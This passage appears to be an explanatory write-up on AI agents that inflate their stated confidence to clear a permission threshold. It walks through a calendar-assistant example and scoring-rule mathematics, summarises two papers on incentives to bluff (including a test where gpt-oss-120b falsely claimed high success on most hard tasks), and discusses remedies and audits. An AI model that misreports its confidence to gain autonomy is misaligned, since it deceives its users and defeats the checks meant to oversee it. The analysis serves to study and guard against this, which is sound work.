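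For the calendar assistant, asking for a rating after each meeting is probably easier than finding two forecasters that both know the true probabilities. Hudson's experiments did not include a decision scoring rule, so they don't show which method would work better in practice.

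## An agent that gains by overstating its confidence

If the calendar assistant believes there is at least a 0.8 probability that the user wants a meeting, it accepts the invitation without asking her. Suppose a separate program enforces this rule by letting the assistant accept without asking only if the probability it states is at least 0.8. Suppose also that the developers reward the assistant both for a low squared error in its forecasts and for every invitation it handles without interrupting her. The assistant then has a reason to state a higher probability than it believes.

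### How a bonus for acting spoils a proper score

Suppose the assistant's belief about an invitation is 0.7. If it states 0.7, it has to ask, and its expected squared error is 0.21. If it states 0.8, it may act, and its expected squared error is 0.22. Overstating raises its expected loss by (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01, or by about 0.028 under logarithmic loss. If acting is worth more to the assistant than the added loss, it does better by overstating.

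When its belief p is below the threshold t, the assistant gains by overstating whenever the bonus for acting exceeds (t − p)². With a bonus of 0.04, it states 0.8 for every belief between 0.6 and 0.8. The user loses time as a result, because accepting at a belief of 0.7 wastes three minutes on average, while a query takes two.

A smaller bonus narrows the range of beliefs at which the agent gains by overstating, but can't eliminate it, since beliefs just below the threshold need only a tiny overstatement. The sum of a proper score and a bonus for acting is therefore not proper. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for smooth bonuses that depend only on the report: the sum stays strictly proper only if the bonus is the same for every report. The expected score is flat at its maximum, so a tiny departure from honesty barely lowers it,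 while the bonus changes immediately.

The result is different if the payment for acting depends on whether the user is satisfied. Let acting pay 1 − t if she wanted the meeting and cost t if she didn't. At a belief of p, the expected payment is

p(1 − t) − (1 − p)t = p − t,

which is positive only when p is above the threshold. The table gives the assistant's expected total, the payment minus the squared error, at a belief of 0.7.

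| What acting pays | States 0.7 and asks | States 0.8 and acts |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.21 | −0.22 |
| 0.04 in every case | −0.21 | −0.18 |
| 0.2 if she is satisfied, −0.8 if not | −0.21 | −0.32 |

In the last row, the agent again does best by reporting its true confidence. The reward in that row is one of the threshold scores that can be mixed to make any proper score, so adding it to squared error gives another strictly proper score.

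The developers can get such a payment by counting the user's minutes. When the assistant accepts a meeting she wanted, it saves her a two-minute query. When it accepts one she didn't want, it saves the same two minutes but wastes ten, a net loss of eight. The gain of two and the loss of eight are ten times the 0.2 and 0.8 in the table. An assistant has a reason to seek permission to act when its confidence is below 0.8 if it values permission itself, but not if it values acting only for the minutes it saves her.

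A penalty for mistakes must be the right size to stop the assistant from misstating its confidence. If the assistant gains 1 for a satisfied user and loses 1 for a dissatisfied one, acting breaks even at a belief of 0.5, and the assistant overstates its confidence once its belief reaches about 0.54. If it gains 0.1 and loses 0.9 instead, acting breaks even at 0.9. An assistant with a belief of 0.85 then gains by stating slightly less than 0.8, so it asks when it should have acted.

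Economists and computer scientists knew about this conflict before language models existed. In *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, Boutilier (2011) considered an expert who cares which decision follows from a forecast, and devised scoring rules that give the expert a reason to report honestly. In the calendar example, developers could offset the assistant's 0.04 bonus for acting by deducting 0.04 each time it acts. They would need to know the size of the bonus, which is harder when the bonus is a side effect of training.

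### Three goals that conflict

Lovén and colleagues study agents that must state their confidence before they act, such as a coding agent that says how sure it is of a change before making it. They define three goals:

- Helpfulness is the average task reward of the actions the agent selects, whether or not it gets permission to carry them out.
- Calibration is the average score of its stated confidence, which is highest when the agent states the true chance of success for every single task.
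- Autonomy is the average probability that the agent gets permission.

Their impossibility theorem shows that no agent can maximize all three if, for some tasks, the most rewarding action has a chance of success below the threshold. On such a task, an agent that is both fully helpful and fully calibrated selects that action and states its true chance of success, which is too low for the agent to get permission.

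This proof doesn't rely on incentives, so the theorem also covers an assistant whose payoffs match the user's. That assistant gives up autonomy only on the invitations the user wants it to ask about, so she loses nothing. The more troubling results concern incentives and need further assumptions. One is that the agent knows its chance of success and the user doesn't. Another is that acting earns the agent a reward between 0 and 1 and a refusal earns it nothing, so a mistake never leaves the agent worse off than asking would have. The payments of 0.2 and −0.8 restore honesty because they break this last assumption.

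With a hard threshold, an agent can still reach any two of the goals. For an invitation that the user wants with probability 0.7, the options are as follows.

| Goals reached | What the assistant does | Name for this behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness and calibration | selects "accept", states 0.7 and leaves the decision to her | ask-permission mode |
| Helpfulness and autonomy | selects "accept", states 0.8 and acts | autonomous-sycophant mode |
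| Calibration and autonomy | sends a holding reply that it is 95% sure she will approve of, states 0.95 and acts | conservative-refusal mode |

The last option requires a safe action for every task.

The theorem depends on judging calibration task by task. An assistant that always states the user's overall acceptance rate is calibrated in the usual sense, and if that rate is above 0.8, it never has to ask. Lovén and colleagues exclude this case because the threshold is meant to distinguish between invitations.

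### What changes without a hard threshold

The impossibility result still holds if the chance of permission rises gradually with the stated confidence. Lovén and colleagues then define the threshold as the lowest stated confidence at which permission is at least as likely as refusal. If a helpful and honest assistant's confidence is below this threshold for 30% of invitations, it gets permission for at most 85% of all invitations, compared with 70% under a hard threshold.

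The form of the overstatement does change. Under squared error, a gradual rule leads to an overstatement of roughly

(bonus for acting) × (slope of the approval chance) / 2.

Suppose the chance of approval rises evenly from 0 at a report of 0.6 to 1 at a report of 1, a slope of 2.5. With a bonus of 0.04, the assistant overstates its confidence by 0.05, so it reports 0.75 when it believes 0.7. Any bonus, however small, distorts the report wherever the chance of approval rises with it. If approval instead depends on a hard threshold, the assistant still reports honestly when its belief is far below the threshold, but it reports the threshold itself when its belief is close enough below it.

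Learning also works differently in the two cases. Under a hard threshold, an assistant that raises its report from an honest 0.7 to 0.71 loses a little score and gains no permission, so training by small steps may leave it honest. But if its reports vary enough during training that some reach the threshold of 0.8, the bonus for those reports pulls the average report up. Lovén and colleagues prove this for squared error and symmetric, bell-shaped variation, and give examples of other kinds of variation under which honesty is stable.

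A trained network that states 0.8 does not necessarily hold a private belief of 0.7. Lovén and colleagues stress that their agent's private belief is a modelling device, and that training may shift the number the network produces. The bonus then also damages the agent's self-trust. An assistant whose only forecast is 0.8 estimates its squared error at 0.16, but the actual average has risen from 0.21 to 0.22.

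### An experiment with selected answers

Lovén and colleagues tested the effect of the payoff by selecting answers, without training a model. Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open model, answered 100 questions on arithmetic, general knowledge and programming up to 32 times each. For each question, a program picked the answer with the best total of a squared-error score for its confidence and a bonus if that confidence reached a threshold. The researchers first asked the model to state its confidence, but it stated complete certainty for 93% of the selected answers, so they instead computed confidence from the probabilities the model gave to the words of its answer.

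When the bonus had four times the weight of the score, the squared error of the selected answers was 41% higher than with no bonus. On questions where the model's usual accuracy was below a threshold of 0.7, about 66% of the selected answers had a confidence between 0.7 and 0.8, compared with 19% when the program made no selection. The overstatement grew with the bonus until the bonus and the score had equal weight, then levelled off, since a report just above the threshold already earns the whole bonus. Two other small models, Gemma 2 and Yi, gave similar results.

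The program's formula, not the models, produced the preference for overconfident answers. The experiment therefore confirms which answers the payoff favours, but it can't show that a model would learn to produce them, a question Lovén and colleagues leave open.

### A game in which nobody scores the forecasts

Many users never compute a score and can only stop relying on an agent that disappoints them. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, ask whether concern for its reputation then keeps the agent honest. Their game has two rounds, and in each the user has a task worth 1 to her. She can do it herself and be sure of success, though the effort reduces her payoff by 0.50, or she can pay an AI agent 0.10 to try it. Delegating is better for her if the agent's chance of success is above 0.6.

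The agent knows whether a task is easy for it, with an 85% chance of success, or hard, with a 15% chance, and it reports one of these two numbers to the user. An honest agent reports the true number. A strategic agent reports whichever number will earn it the most in fees, which it keeps even if it fails. The user starts with one probability that the agent is honest and another that it is able. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, compared with 20% for an agent that is not able. The user sees whether the agent succeeds only if she delegates the task.

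A strategic agent won't always report honestly in this game. If the user expected every report to be true, she would blame bad luck when a task failed after a high report, because even easy tasks fail 15% of the time. The agent could then earn a fee from a false high report without harming its reputation.

Reputation restrains the agent in some cases. If one failure would end the user's trust, and the agent gives the first round less than about 46% of the total weight, it should bluff on only some of the hard tasks. If her trust would survive a failure, it should bluff on all of them. A user with greater trust excuses more failures, so greater trust can make the agent's reports worse.

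Arghal and colleagues put one language model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, in the agent's role. They told it its true chance of success, so it did not have to estimate its own ability. Across 100 combinations of the user's beliefs and the weights of the two rounds, it falsely claimed an 85% chance of success on 56% of the hard tasks. It reported its chance correctly on 98% of the easy tasks, so nearly all its false reports were too high. In 16 situations where, according to the theory, the agent should always bluff, it bluffed 72% of the time.

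The prompt told the model that it was a strategic agent, that it should maximise its fees, and that a strategic agent's report need not be true. The 56% therefore measures how the model plays an assigned role, not how often it would mislead a user unprompted. The rate also depends on the wording, and was between 62% and 86% under four other versions of the prompt.

In a second test, the model had to judge its own chance of success on multiple-choice mathematics questions. It answered each question once on its own and once as part of the game, giving 1,088 pairs of answers.

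| | Asked directly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Accuracy | 72.6% | 66.5% |
| Confidence minus accuracy | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Average confidence when right, minus when wrong | 0.285 | 0.139 |
| Accuracy of answers with a confidence of 0.90 or more | 86.8% | 74.0% |

The gap between confidence and accuracy doubled, but nearly two-thirds of the increase came from a drop in accuracy that the researchers could not explain. The reports also became less informative, which is clearer evidence of distortion. In the game, 56% of the stated confidences were exactly 1, and confidence differed only half as much between right and wrong answers as it did outside the game.

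Arghal and colleagues also calculated how much the model's bluffing in the first test would harm a user. A user who takes the reports at face value loses 68% of the benefit of having an honest agent available. Even a user who knows how often the agent bluffs could recover only 29% of that loss, because a high report no longer separates easy tasks from hard ones. Similarly, once the calendar user learns that a stated 0.8 can stand for any belief from 0.6 to 0.8, she can correct the average but not the forecast for a particular meeting.

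### The agent's own model of the user

To choose a report, the agent has to predict whether the user will delegate, so it needs a model of the user. In the main version of the game, the agent stated the payoff it expected from each report, and Arghal and colleagues worked out its predictions from these figures. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the agent put the probability of delegation at only 68% on average. When no failure could have ended her trust, it expected less than half of the next round's fee. Both errors made the agent more cautious than the theory predicts, so a more accurate model of the user would have led it to bluff more.

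In another version, the model directly predicted the probability that the user would delegate after a high report and after a low one. The researchers counted a prediction as right if both numbers were within 0.10 of her true response. The model was right in 66.7% of cases. Always giving the best of four fixed answers, chosen in hindsight, would have been right in 73.0%. The difference could be due to chance, since the 95% interval runs from the model being 13.5 points worse to 1.1 points better. Still, the model's predictions showed no advantage over giving the same answer in every situation.

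A count like this treats a harmless error the same as one that leads to the wrong report. Arghal and colleagues therefore also measured how much the agent lost, and divided the loss according to its cause. For each decision, they compared the payoffs of three reports, all calculated with the user's true response:

1. the report that was really best;
2. the report that would have been best if the agent's prediction had been right;
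3. the report the agent made.

The first payoff minus the second is the loss from a wrong user model, and the second minus the third is the loss from failing to act on the model the agent had. If the three payoffs were 0.10, 0.08 and 0.05, these losses would be 0.02 and 0.03.

The agent lost about 18% of the payoff it could have had. Of this loss, 39% came from wrong predictions and 61% from not acting on its predictions, so a better user model alone would have removed less than half of it.

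In the main version of the game, by contrast, the model wrote down the expected payoffs before choosing, and when they differed, it picked the report with the higher total 95% of the time. Doing so may have helped it act on its predictions, even though they were still wrong. The prompt also differed in other ways, and the researchers take the difference in results as a sign that the form of the question changes the behaviour it is meant to measure.

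### Remedies

If the squared error counts w times as much, the assistant overstates only when its belief is less than √(bonus/w) below the threshold. With a bonus of 0.04, a weight of 4 shrinks the range from 0.6–0.8 to 0.7–0.8, and a weight of 100 shrinks it to 0.78–0.8. In the experiment with selected answers, there was less overstatement when the score counted for more relative to the bonus. Neither of the two papers tests this by training an agent.

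The choice of score matters more at high thresholds. If the threshold is 0.99 and the belief is 0.9, reporting 0.99 raises the expected squared error by 0.008 but the expected logarithmic loss by 0.14. Lovén and colleagues still favour squared error, partly because a given incentive then shifts reports by the same amount at every belief, which makes the shift easier to correct.

**A higher threshold.** The user can also allow for the exaggeration. Lovén and colleagues prove that, under squared error, she gets exactly the decisions she wants by raising the threshold by √(bonus/w). With a bonus of 0.04 and a weight of 4, she would raise it from 0.8 to 0.9. The assistant would still overstate beliefs between 0.8 and 0.9, reporting them as 0.9, but it would report all others truthfully and act only when its belief was at least 0.8. The method requires her to know the bonus, which must be the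 same for every invitation. With the same bonus and a weight of 1, the threshold would have to be 1, and for any larger bonus no threshold would be high enough. Neither paper tests this correction.

The program could draw a new threshold for each invitation after the assistant has stated its forecast. This doesn't help if acting still brings a fixed bonus. With thresholds drawn evenly from 0.75 to 0.85 and a bonus of 0.04, an assistant that believes 0.7 states 0.85 to be sure of permission, which is a larger exaggeration than before. With thresholds drawn evenly from 0 to 1, it overstates by only 0.02, but it gets permission to act on 72% of the invitations it should ask about.

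Random thresholds work better when combined with the outcome-based payment. Suppose the threshold t is drawn evenly from 0 to 1, and acting earns the assistant 1 − t if its belief is right and loses it t if the belief is wrong. The average payment then falls by half the squared error of the report, as in the first section, so the developers need no other score. However, the assistant will sometimes act on a belief of 0.3, and the developers must control what acting is worth to it. Lovén and colleagues point out that repairs based on randomisation are unavailable when the agent values acting regardless of any score. They did not include random thresholds in their experiment.

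**Audits of past forecasts.** A user can compare an assistant's forecasts of 0.8 with what she wanted. To tell a true rate of 0.8 from one of 0.7, with at most a 5% chance of error either way, she needs about 200 forecasts. To tell it from 0.75, she needs about 750. Lovén and colleagues prove that, for any test, halving the exaggeration roughly quadruples the number of cases needed. Claims of certainty are easier to check. If an assistant states a probability of 1 but is right 90% of the time, 29 cases give a 95% chance of at least one failure.

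An unusual number of forecasts just above the threshold would give an earlier warning, because it can be detected before the outcomes are known. The selected answers in the experiment clustered there. But an assistant could avoid detection by spreading out its exaggerated forecasts, and many honest forecasts may also fall in that range. Neither paper tests whether expecting an audit makes an agent more honest.

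Arghal and colleagues tested reputation over only two rounds, and the model still bluffed on most hard tasks. Their theory also gives a reason to doubt that a longer record would prevent bluffing, because an agent with a good reputation can risk a failure. But a long record supplies the cases that an audit needs. The calendar user also has an advantage over the user in the game, who learns nothing about the agent when she does the task herself. If the assistant asks the calendar user about an invitation, her answer still shows how good its forecast was, so it can't hide a bad forecast by handing the decision back.

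**Separate roles.** The developers could train the user model only on its prediction loss and use another part of the assistant to choose actions. Lovén and colleagues prove that this removes the incentive to overstate, provided that the forecasting part has the true probability that the chosen action will succeed. But if the forecasts are typically off by a small amount σ, the number of doubtful invitations that wrongly get through grows in proportion to σ, while the loss in score grows only with σ². An assistant could therefore have a nearly perfect score and still act too often on invitations close to the threshold. The paper reports no experiment on this remedy either.
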